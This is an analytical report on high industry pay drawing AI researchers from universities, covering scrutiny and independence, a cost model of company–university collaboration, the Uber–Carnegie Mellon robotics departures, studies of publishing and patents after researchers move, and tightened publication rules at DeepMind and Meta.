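Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, of Stanford and the University of Texas, worry more about expertise gathering in a "Silicon Tower" than about secrecy. Staff at the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can use. At OpenAI, the two say, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Someone who has never worked that way will find it hard to foresee what such systems can do, or to write good rules for them.

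Their argument could also support joining a lab. If the people who understand AI best are those who use the newest models, a professor who refuses to join falls behind and becomes less useful as a critic. On this view, society needs experts inside the companies, as long as they can speak openly or later return to universities. Gonzalez's doubts about returning therefore matter for scrutiny as well as for teaching.

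Outsiders also don't need early access to everything. A few months' delay matters little to independent experts who test whether a released chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and they can do much of that work with ordinary access. But delay matters a great deal to those who study risks from models that companies use internally before release. They need the company's cooperation, however many of them stay in universities.

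High pay can weaken scrutiny even if nobody leaves academia. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that simply knowing that tech companies are hiring can restrict what researchers study and recommend. He said most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. In May 2026 he announced that he would never work for a big technology company.

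This pressure grows with the pay gap. Suppose a young professor has a one-in-ten chance of a job that would pay $1 million a year more for four years, and a harsh paper about the company would end that chance. The paper would cost her an expected $400,000, about three times an assistant professor's median nine-month salary. If the job paid only $50,000 a year more, the expected cost would be $20,000. But companies don't always avoid critics. OpenAI hired Jacob Tsimerman a year after he co-wrote a paper on how AI could kill most of humanity.

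### The economists who study AI and jobs

In 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors, Alexander Imas, Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. The question of independence is unusually clear in their case, because they study how their employers' products affect other people's jobs. All three had published research on the possible economic benefits of highly advanced AI before they joined, so there is no need to assume that company pay changed their views. The concern is whether they will be able to report findings that are bad for the companies.

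Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation focused on AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that public debate would suffer if the new hires couldn't speak freely. "There isn't an endless bench of experts" who understand the technology and have the public's trust, she said. She was confident that the new hires would press their employers to release more data, and noted that Anthropic already shares data on how people use its Claude models.

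Brad Carson, a former university president, was more pessimistic. He compared the economists to climate researchers at Exxon, and said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so readers can't check the claim. Carson chairs a political fundraising group supported by Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms, so he has little obvious reason to invent it.

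The companies say they want the research for its own sake. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says its work produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Malik said much the same about Facebook in 2018. Some labs have since tightened their publication rules. A tenured professor who returns from leave is free to publish again but may still own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation.

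Her own judgement may also shift without any pressure from a manager. Farnam Street's *Can One Person Successfully Play Different Roles* quotes the abstract of a psychology paper which found that ties to an interested party easily influence someone's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when the person has clear incentives to be objective. The paper isn't about economists or AI, but if the result applies here, disclosing a tie warns readers about the bias without removing it.

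Companies' best reply to concerns about independence is that insiders can see data and models that outsiders can't. In July 2026, Google published a report that found AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. A university economist could not have examined Google's usage records without its permission, and could not tell from the report alone whether Google would have published the opposite finding.

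Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, doubts that such data answer the main question. She had pushed OpenAI to share figures on how people use ChatGPT. But she said that a worker's conversations with a chatbot don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace him, whereas watching his company redesign its workflow would. Outsiders can study employers and use government records. Akcigit and colleagues measured how AI companies pay and recruit without data from the companies.

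Their earnings data stop in 2021, which shows the drawback of that approach. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, argues that his team's quick publishing helps governments and businesses act "while the window for making decisions is still open". Independent economists could use government records to check such findings, but only if the records were available sooner and enough economists still worked outside the companies.

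Leaving a university doesn't necessarily reduce an economist's influence. A friend who works on Capitol Hill told Casper that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July while working for Anthropic, which said he serves as an independent expert. Casper would accept money from AI labs if it came through a third party, because federal funding for science has become so uncertain.

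## How high pay changes collaboration between companies and universities

Most academics who work with a company never become its employees. A professor may write a paper with engineers at Microsoft or send a student to Google for the summer while keeping her university job. As industry pay rises, each hour that a company's researcher spends with an academic partner costs the company more, but the partner's students also become more valuable as future employees.

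### Forms of collaboration

Collaboration here means work that a company and a university do together while each keeps its own staff, so it excludes joint appointments. It takes four main forms.

| Form | What the company gives | What the company mainly gets |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authored paper | Its researchers' time, often with computing power | Ideas, and a close look at the co-authors |
| Sponsored project | Money for a professor's group | Early knowledge of the results, and goodwill |
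| Internship | A student's wages and a supervisor's time | The student's work, and a long trial before any job offer |
| Shared data or computing credits | Access to its data, or free time on its machines | Research that uses its products, and students who know its tools |

Co-authored papers and internships take a lot of company researchers' time, while sponsored projects and computing credits take very little. If researchers' time becomes more expensive, one would expect companies to write fewer joint papers and give more money and credits instead.

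### When a company gains from working with a university

A company gains from a joint project when:

ideas gained + hiring value > researchers' time + expected cost of leaks

Ideas gained are what the company learns that it could not have learned as cheaply alone. Hiring value is what the company saves by getting to know possible recruits before its rivals do. The expected cost of leaks is the chance that a partner reveals a secret, multiplied by the damage that would cause.

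Higher pay makes researchers' time on joint papers more expensive for companies. At the top-1% pay threshold that Akcigit and colleagues report for AI researchers in industry, someone working 2,000 hours a year earned about $300 an hour in 2001 and $970 an hour in 2021, in 2015 dollars. A joint paper that took 100 hours of that person's time therefore cost the company about $30,000 in 2001 and $97,000 in 2021. The increase was much smaller for everyone else.

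| Company researcher | 100 hours, earlier | 100 hours, later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% threshold (2001, 2021) | $30,000 | $97,000 | 3.3 times |
| Top 10% threshold (2001, 2021) | $12,000 | $26,000 | 2.2 times |
| Average man (2001–2010, 2011–2021) | $6,000 | $7,900 | 1.3 times |

The cost of researchers' time has hardly changed for most joint papers, but it matters for the few people academics most want to work with. At Matt Deitke's reported pay of $62.5 million a year from Meta, 100 hours of his time would cost $3.1 million.

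High pay also raises the hiring value of an internship. A company that has watched a student work for three months is less likely to spend a large salary on the wrong person, and it may persuade her to sign before other companies make offers. Suppose knowing a recruit in advance saves the company half a year of a top researcher's pay, and one intern in three accepts a job. The hiring value of an intern is then a sixth of a year's pay, or $99,000 in 2001 and $323,000 in 2021. After subtracting the cost of 100 hours of supervision, the company's net gain is $69,000 in 2001 and $226,000 in 2021.

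If the partner is a 55-year-old professor who will never leave her university, the company has no chance of hiring her. It will therefore collaborate only if her ideas are worth at least $97,000 more than the expected cost of leaks, compared with $30,000 in 2001.

If the cost of staff time and the saving from a hire both rise in line with pay, higher pay makes a project more attractive to a company when the chance of a hire, multiplied by the saving as a share of a year's pay, is greater than the share of a year the project takes. For example, a 100-hour project takes 5% of a year, so if a hire saves half a year's pay, the chance of a hire has to be above 10%. High pay should therefore draw companies towards students and young researchers and away from settled professors, and it could either increase or reduce the total amount of collaboration.

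The benefit of working with universities and the risk of leaks probably change too. Companies pay more partly because good ideas are worth more to them, which also gives them more reason to look for ideas in universities. But leaks do more damage when ideas are worth more, and they are more likely when a rival can offer a co-author or student several times their salary to bring over what they have learned.

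### When a university gains

A university gains money, data, computing power and practical research problems from a joint project, and its students gain contacts. In return, it gives up its professors' time and may have to accept limits on what they publish. The company may also hire away the people working on the project.

Suppose a project brings a university $300,000, and losing the professor who runs it would cost $2 million in lost grants, an empty post and equipping a new laboratory. If working with the company makes her 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss is $200,000 and the project is worthwhile. If higher industry pay raises that increase to 20 points, the expected loss is $400,000 and the project is no longer worthwhile. The calculation includes only the risk added by the collaboration, because a company can also recruit professors it has never worked with.

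### Uber and Carnegie Mellon

The best-documented case of a partnership that turned into recruitment began on 2 February 2015, when Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced an agreement with Uber, a ride-hailing company that wanted to develop self-driving cars. Uber would open an Advanced Technologies Center near the Pittsburgh campus. Its staff would do research with the university's faculty, staff and students on campus and at the National Robotics Engineering Center, a university centre that builds robots under contract. Uber also promised to fund professorships and graduate fellowships.

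Uber hired some 40 people from the robotics centre within about four months. *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet* (Kell, 2015) cites a Wall Street Journal count of 34 engineers and six principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects and win funding for them. A blog post, *The market for robotics talent* (2015), quotes the Journal's article, in which a researcher at the centre said that Uber had offered some scientists bonuses of hundreds of thousands of dollars and twice their salaries. The centre's director, Tony Stentz, stepped down in March. The centre said that he planned to take leave "to pursue new technical opportunities" (NREC, 2015), and Motherboard later reported that he was among the people Uber had hired.

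Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, described a difficult three weeks in which the university tried to work out how to continue its research. The centre also had to raise salaries quickly to keep its remaining staff, according to Higher Ed Dive.

In June the university said it was still working to finalise the partnership. In September Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a robotics professorship and three fellowships (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Here's why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon*). *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, found that the two had not worked together on a single project. Moore said they hadn't got around to it. A spokesman for his school said in Government Technology's *Earlier reports of Uber, Carnegie Mellon driverless vehicle partnership a misconception* that the joint venture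 "just didn't happen".

The robotics centre had brought in about $27 million a year before Uber arrived. Reuters reported a projection of $14 million for the year after the departures and $17 million for the next. Fontaine's *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'* gives $17 million to $18 million for the first year, against an earlier average of $25 million to $27 million. On the Reuters figures, the projected two-year shortfall was $23 million, about four times Uber's gift. That shortfall overstates the harm, since much of the money would have paid people who had left.

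The centre recovered, but it won new contracts faster than it replaced staff. It had employed about 140 people before the departures and about 100 a year later. By early 2016 it had won four federal contracts worth $11 million over three years. Herman Herman, who succeeded Stentz, told Motherboard later that year that the staff was back up to about 115. He said projects that had lost two people out of ten carried on without much trouble, but a project that lost nine out of ten was hard to continue. The centre ended two projects after delivering what it had promised. The university expanded its master's programmes in robotics by a third, partly in response to the departures.

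In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a startup called Aurora (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). By then the unit employed about 1,200 people, many of them in Pittsburgh, and was using up roughly $500 million a year, according to The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation*.

The rule above helps explain why the joint research never started. At first, Uber could learn what the centre knew only by working with its people. Once Uber had hired 40 of them, it had little more to learn from a joint project, which would still have taken up engineers' time and risked leaks. A gift took up no engineers' time and kept Uber on good terms with a source of recruits. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Reuters that the university would be the best source of new employees for Uber,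 so a cordial relationship made sense.

Whether the partnership caused the departures is less clear. Uber's chief product officer said the company had chosen Pittsburgh because of the university, so it might have recruited from the centre without any agreement. Two other partnerships suggest that working with a car or ride-hailing company need not lead to departures. Uber began a similar partnership with the University of Arizona in August 2015. By the following March, the university had funded research under way and had lost no staff to Uber. Carnegie Mellon had worked with General Motors on self-driving technology since 2000. A General Motors spokesman said in TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* that this agreement was unaffected because it was with the university and not with individual researchers.

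Herman doubted that working together would have gone better than working apart. He said that companies and universities have different aims, and that a forced partnership might be worse than none.

### Do star salaries undervalue teamwork?

Uber hired a team. Meta's largest offers went to individuals, and some critics think this misunderstands how research works. Sanders and Schneier make the case in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay that first appeared in *Nature*. They trace very high salaries to the software industry's old belief in the "10x engineer", someone who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. Their argument runs as follows:

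1. Companies pay enormous sums to individuals because they think that individuals produce the breakthroughs.
2. Teams produce most important science. A study of papers from 1900 to 2011 found that larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for authors citing themselves. The best-cited scientists' most influential papers tend to have many authors, and Nobel laureates work in larger teams than they used to.
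3. Money therefore does more for science when it builds strong institutions than when it goes to a few people.
4. Universities should not copy the companies. They should raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs and limit the growth of pay for well-known professors.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the second claim to the third, because teams can matter a great deal and still depend heavily on their leaders. A reader of Schneier's blog replied to the essay that football is also a team sport, and that a player like Cristiano Ronaldo raises the whole team's performance.

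Suppose each member of a research team produces work worth $1 million a year, and a very good leader makes everyone 10% more productive. In a team of five she adds $500,000 a year, and in a team of fifty she adds $5 million. The larger the team, the more a company should be willing to pay for a good leader. If this is right, growing teams are a reason to expect higher pay at the top.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to about 149,000 papers from AI conferences. Each additional co-author went with about 8% more citations within three years. Each additional point in a team's average h-index, a measure of researchers' standing, went with about 2.5% more. Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers that have each received at least 20 citations. By these estimates, four more co-authors go with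 37% more citations, and ten more points of average h-index with 28% more. Neither figure is a clean measure of quality, because a paper with more authors has more people to promote it, and highly cited researchers attract more citations partly because they are already well known.

Companies that pay for stars also organise their work in teams. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared 100 popular AI code projects by purely academic teams with 100 that had at least one company author. The projects with company authors averaged 29 main contributors, compared with 17 for the academic ones, and spread the work more evenly among them. This suggests that companies don't rely on lone geniuses, though the results may not hold for less popular projects.

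Carnegie Mellon's experience supports both sides. The robotics centre lost about 29% of its staff and between 28% and 48% of its funding, depending on the figures used. If the larger figure is right, the people who left had been bringing in more than their share of the money, which is unsurprising because six of them led projects. Yet the centre found a new director within weeks, won new contracts within about a year and outlasted Uber's self-driving unit. This fits Sanders and Schneier's view that a well-designed institution survives the loss of any one person.

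The disagreement matters for their advice to universities. If leaders matter as much as companies seem to think, a university that limits the pay of its best-known professors will save money but lose the people whose departure would harm it most. If most of the work depends on the team, a university can lose a few leaders without much harm, and higher stipends will do more good.

### Joint papers have become more common

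Several studies have counted joint papers between companies and universities, and most found that they became more common as pay rose. This suggests that the cost of researchers' time was not the main influence on collaboration.

Liang and colleagues classified AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their authors worked in universities, companies or both. Joint papers increased, as did every other kind, and purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took affiliations from the papers, found that both the number and the share of joint papers at leading conferences had risen since 2017 and 2018. In Houssard's sample of about 9,300 papers with published code, 15.5% were joint and 5.1% were by companies alone, so about three quarters of the papers with a company author also had an academic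 one.

The companies that pay the most do not collaborate the most with universities. In *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Microsoft's Asian research laboratory leads the list of companies with 612 papers, followed by Alibaba with 544. Meta has 98 and Google 57. High pay could be part of the reason, but another is that the universities listed are mostly Chinese and have close ties to Alibaba and to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

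Liang and colleagues also examined who writes joint papers, using a statistical method to divide authors into junior and senior groups. Junior company researchers on joint papers had published their first paper about seven years earlier and had an average h-index of 9, compared with about five years and an h-index of 5 on papers by companies alone. Companies seem to put more accomplished people on joint papers than on their own, so these researchers' time probably costs more than average.

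The junior academics on joint papers had been publishing for just under four years, so many of them were probably doctoral students. Joint papers with an academic first author and a company last author were among the fastest-growing kinds. In AI, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it, so papers written during internships would often list authors in this order. The pattern is consistent with the prediction that companies will concentrate on partners they might hire, but also with the simpler explanation that students do most of the work on all academic papers.

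*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of experimental papers with at least one company author has declined in recent years. The share written jointly with universities could still be growing if the share written by companies alone has fallen by more. The paper suggests that the remaining company papers may essentially be academic research by people with academic backgrounds.

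### Company funding

Sponsored projects take up little of a company's time, so higher pay should not discourage them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

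Joint papers also increased during much of the rise, so companies were evidently giving both more money and more of their researchers' time, although the rise alone would also fit companies replacing time with money. The fall after 2020 came before the largest pay offers. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving from conferences to cheaper and faster ways of publishing, and were also cutting costs.

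These percentages are minimums because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. They also leave out much of the help companies give as computing credits, data or access to models, and gifts like Uber's professorship unless the professor thanks Uber in a paper.

### Do company papers mostly cite one another?

Collaboration should also help ideas travel between companies and universities, and citations are one way to track this. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers tend to cite other company-funded papers, but the tendency is much weaker than they claim in their abstract. They write there that company-funded papers predominantly cite each other, which would mean that company money is creating a separate literature.

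Researchers sorted papers into three groups: those funded by companies, those funded by public or nonprofit bodies, and those with no declared funding. They then calculated what percentage of each group's references went to company-funded papers. For the company-funded group, this was 2 percentage points above the average of all three groups, or about 3 points above the average of the other two. The tendency to cite papers from the same group was stronger in the other two groups.

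Studies that sort papers by the authors' employers also find a moderate preference for citing work from the same sector, beyond what the number of papers would predict. Liang and colleagues found that this preference was stronger in company teams than in academic ones, and called this an "industry bubble". *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found the same in 17,783 papers from the three main language processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. But more than half of the references in company papers still went to purely academic work, and joint company-university papers received about 30% of all references by the end of the period.

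Zhao and colleagues also measured whether universities and companies were working on the same things. They trained a program to find the names of methods, tools, datasets and performance measures in each paper, and compared how often each name appeared in academic and company papers. The two groups of papers became more alike over the two decades, and the change was fastest after 2018. Much of this may have happened without contact between universities and companies, because nearly everybody in the field adopted the transformer within a few years of 2017.

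Language processing research up to 2022 shows little sign of the separation that economists usually worry high pay will cause, between people who have knowledge and people who could use it. Academic papers that drew evenly on academic, company and joint work were slightly closer in content to company papers, and company papers that did the same were slightly closer to academic ones. The link is weak, though. Papers that cited all three kinds of work equally scored about 0.02 higher on similarity than papers that cited only one kind, while papers typically differ from the average by about 0.04.

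Computing power may have more to do with citation habits than pay does. Zhao and colleagues identified 642 papers that mentioned specialised chips or related software, which they took as a sign that the work needed a lot of computing. These papers cited academic work less than other papers did, even those with a similar date, team size and number of references.

### Why the effect of pay is still unknown

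None of these studies isolates the effect of pay on collaboration. Those that count joint papers, funding and citations have no data on pay. Miserocchi and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause, but they estimate the effect of having a conference paper accepted, not the effect of pay. Pay also rose sharply while costly computing was spreading and companies were tightening their rules on publishing, and each of those changes would affect collaboration on its own.

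The effect of Meta's sudden pay increase in 2025 on collaboration with universities is hard to isolate, because the company also cut back FAIR. Even if the number of joint papers by Meta's researchers fell after the increase, compared with the number at a company that did not raise its offers, either change could have caused the fall.

A better test would compare researchers within the same company. If the cost of researchers' time limits collaboration, the best-paid researchers should give up joint papers first, while colleagues on ordinary salaries continue much as before. If company secrecy is the cause, joint papers should fall for both groups. Economists could run this comparison on the Census data up to 2021.

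## What is published and shared after researchers move

A paper that a company writes with a university contains only what the company has agreed to release. Researchers who leave a university for a company lose much of their say over what they can release, so people who worry about high pay expect them to share less. In the Census data, researchers publish far fewer papers and obtain more patents after moving. But the data end before some leading companies tightened their publication rules, and they omit much of what researchers can share.

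### Papers, code, data, weights and patents

A researcher can be open about one part of her work and secretive about another.

| What she releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and the results |
| Code | Rerun or adapt the experiment, given the data and enough chips |
| Data | Train other models on it, or search it for errors |
| Model weights | Run, test and modify the finished model without paying to train it |
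| Patent | Read how the invention works, but not use it without permission until the patent expires |

Weights are a model's parameter values after training. If a company releases the weights but not the training data, outsiders can run the model but can't check whether a high test score resulted from test answers in that data.

Houssard argues that academics mostly write code to publish papers, because citations advance their careers, while in companies good code earns a researcher a reputation among engineers and may earn the employer money. Someone who moves to a company could therefore write fewer papers but share more useful code, which a count of papers would not show.

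### How the event study works

The best evidence on what happens after a move is the event study by Akcigit and colleagues, which compares academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities between 2004 and 2018. They built it in three steps:

1. They took only people who had spent the previous four years in universities.
2. They kept people who left only if they stayed out of universities for the year of the move and the next three. They kept people who changed universities only if they stayed in universities for the same period.
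3. They dropped the calendar year just before the move, because people who are looking for a job may already be working less. The year before that became the baseline.

For the number of papers, the model is:

expected papers = exp(person's usual level + effect of field, age and year + β)

Three years after the move, researchers who went to industry wrote 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison. The effect of going to industry, β, is estimated separately for each year before and after the move. For that year β is −1.04, which gives a change of exp(−1.04) − 1, or −65%.

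This fall is relative to the change in output among researchers who move between universities. Suppose one researcher goes to a company and drops from two papers a year to one, while another changes universities and rises from three to four. The first researcher's output has halved and the second's has grown by a third. The method would report a fall of 62.5% (0.5 divided by 1.33, minus 1), although the first researcher's output fell by 50%.

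### What changed after the move

The table gives the estimates for people who went to industry, relative to people who changed universities. Year 0 is the year of the move.

| Year | Chance of publishing any paper | Number of papers | Chance of any patent | Number of patents | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 points | −25% | +3 points | +240% | +34% |
| 1 | −29 points | −49% | +6 points | +1,230% | +45% |
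| 2 | −29 points | −59% | +7 points | +640% | +57% |
| 3 | −30 points | −65% | +6 points | +530% | +63% |

In the baseline year, 65% of the people who later went to industry published something. A drop of 30 points leaves about 35%, which is a reduction of nearly half, though Akcigit and colleagues call it one-third.

Researchers who kept publishing after the move also published less. Before the move, the whole group averaged 2.09 papers a year, or about 3.2 for each person who published. Assuming the group would otherwise have stayed at that level, its estimated average three years after the move was about 0.74 papers, or 2.1 for each person who still published.

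Nearly all of the drop in the chance of publishing came within a year of moving, while the number of papers kept falling for three years. Papers often take a year or more to appear, so some of those published in the first two years probably reported work done at the university. Most of that work would have come out by the third year, so the last row is the best guide to how much people publish once they have settled in a company.

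### Why the patent figure is less impressive than it looks

Before moving to industry, researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year. A 530% rise brings that to about 0.38, so the average researcher gained roughly one extra patent every three years and published about four fewer papers over the same period. Even after the rise, about nine in ten obtained no patent in a given year.

There are so few patents that a handful of prolific inventors can change the estimate a lot. The data are consistent with about 2 to 18 times as many patents. The estimate for papers is much more precise, at 57% to 71% fewer.

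The biggest increase in patents came one year after the move, but patent offices usually take around two years to grant an application. If the economists dated patents by when they were granted, some of the early increase came from applications that researchers filed before they moved.

### Patents also disclose

Akcigit and colleagues interpret the change from papers to patents as a shift from open science towards proprietary innovation. That fairly describes who may use the results, but patents also make ideas public. An inventor has to describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to follow, and American applications normally become public 18 months after filing. Patenting an idea therefore reveals more than keeping it inside the company.

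Patents offer AI companies little protection. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许悦, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, quotes two researchers who study the industry. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that drug companies can publish their findings because patents protect them, while AI companies usually gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of the transformer paper, saying that Google patented some aspects of the technology but nobody paid Google for it.

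If Ahmed is right, AI companies that don't publish a finding mainly keep it secret. Counts of papers and patents can't distinguish a researcher who keeps a valuable discovery secret from one who spent the year fixing bugs. The fall in papers is therefore good evidence that researchers who move publish less, but weaker evidence that they keep more of their findings secret.

### Who is in the comparison

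Comparing only people who changed jobs still leaves selection bias from their choice between a company and another university. A young researcher tired of writing papers is more likely to choose a company, and would probably have published less wherever she went.

The check for drift before the move is fairly convincing for papers, because the gap between the two groups changed by less than 10% over the earlier years. The patent estimates are so imprecise that the check could have missed a large change.

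The rules for staying in the sample probably exaggerate the fall in publications. Suppose ten people change universities. Seven publish four papers a year, and three publish one a year and leave academia within two years. The ten average 3.1 papers a year, but the sample would include only the seven who stayed, who average four. Someone who moved to a company and published one paper a year would be 68% below the average for all ten but 75% below the average for the seven.

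The study also leaves out people who returned to a university soon after trying industry, so its estimates describe lasting moves. The people who returned may have kept publishing more than those who stayed in industry.

The 65% is an average over every kind of employer, from hospitals to technology companies, so it isn't an estimate for Google or Meta. Both ran large labs that published many papers during the study period. Researchers who joined them may have kept publishing, unlike those who joined an insurer, who probably stopped.

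### Industry's share of papers and patents

Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI researchers grew faster than its share of papers, as would be expected if researchers publish much less after they move to industry.

| Industry's share of | 2001 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 48% | 68% |
| AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents | 86% | 95% |

These shares imply that the average university researcher wrote 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher in 2001 and about 4.5 times as many around 2020. The gap grew partly because people stay in the data after they stop publishing, so industry accumulates people who wrote a paper as students and never wrote another.

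Companies already held most AI patents in 2001, so their share had little room to grow. Universities' share of AI patents fell from 14% to 5%, a much larger proportional drop than in their share of papers, which fell from 73% to 68%.

The literature has not shrunk, even though researchers publish less after leaving academia. If about 400 academics leave each year and each publishes 1.35 fewer papers a year, each year's leavers publish about 540 fewer papers annually. The true loss is smaller because several of them may have worked on the same paper. Five leading AI conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, 3,190 more than the year before, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. The more important question is whether anyone else can find out what the missing papers would have reported.

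### Fewer company papers at conferences

The percentage of experimental papers at those five conferences with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, but it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014.

The share of papers with company funding can fall while the number of such papers stays about the same. The five conferences published 5,921 papers in 2020 and 6,995 in 2022. If the share with company funding fell from 11% to 9%, as Gnewuch and Ruas found at a different set of conferences, the number would have fallen only from about 650 to 630.

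Researchers who moved also released some of their work outside conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas note that Meta published its report on the LLaMA language model as a preprint instead of at a conference. Readers got the information, but no reviewer had checked it first. Gnewuch and Ruas worry that errors in such reports are less likely to be corrected, and that companies that need conferences less will stop sponsoring them.

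### Better documentation in the papers that remain

Published AI research became much easier to check over the same decade. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Kevin Coakley and three colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 conference papers and record whether each experimental paper included each of seven things that help others repeat the work, such as code, public data and a description of the hardware. They checked the model's answers against 160 papers they had read themselves.

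From 2014 to 2024, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share using open data rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%.

The researchers used these figures to estimate what share of papers another team could reproduce. An earlier project had reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% shared only data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%.

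The 86% comes from seven papers, six of which the earlier team reproduced. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 71% and the estimate for 2024 about 55%. The improvement since 2014 would still be large, but the exact level is little more than a guess. The program also checked only whether a paper linked to code, not whether the code worked.

Four of the five conferences introduced checklists that ask authors to document their experiments. The improvement began before the checklists and, on the whole, did not speed up after them. Coakley and colleagues conclude that habits in the field were already changing.

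Papers with company authors documented their experiments less thoroughly than academic papers until 2017, and generally more thoroughly from 2018. One exception is code, which purely academic papers shared more often in 2024 at all five conferences studied. Company papers did better on other items, such as explaining how they had divided their data between training and testing.

Published papers can become better documented even as companies become more secretive overall. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, 40 of them with code. It then withholds its 50 most valuable results, none of which would have included code. The share of its papers with code doubles from 40% to 80%, although outsiders learn less than before. Coakley and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may now release mainly work whose code no longer gives them an edge.

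### What companies hold back

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company tightening its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and Google's other researchers, according to figures cited by the news site Sifted.

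The six-month embargo applies to work the company considers strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a researcher at the company, from the same report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

A six-month embargo can cover most of the period in which a new method gives its owner an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google briefly had the strongest model in late 2025 and had fallen behind several rivals by the following August. Six months is short for most of science, though. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers cite work from two years earlier more than work of any other age.

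DeepMind also held back results that showed Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, researchers said in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google may have withheld the OpenAI work to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing similar papers about Gemini. Users of both companies' products lost information that a university researcher would have been free to publish.

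In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust because it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Outsiders who want to check a company's safety claims need a model card more than a research paper.

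DeepMind's research has since moved closer to Google's products. AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, had more than two million users in 190 countries by 2025. Within about a year, most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers had been given other work, according to a Financial Times analysis described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

In August 2026 DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day. His successor reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence, while Google said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy.

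Meta had an even stronger reputation for openness. In May 2024, FAIR's founding director Yann LeCun argued in a public dispute with Elon Musk that work counts as science only if its authors publish it in enough detail for others to reproduce. A year later Meta was making its record offers for the superintelligence laboratory while cutting back FAIR, so the researchers it most wanted were no longer joining the part of the company that published most freely.

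### What companies still publish

Newer AI companies publish very few papers and preprints. A team led by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, examined all 317 AI companies that had been private and worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had no paper or preprint with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, 许悦 reports. Together the companies produced 2,077 such papers and preprints, and in 2025 they accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers.

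OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the citations. Only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers counted, though many of the others are not researchers, and some contributed to papers that someone else led.

The count leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thinks it matters little whether a result appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the result and build on it.

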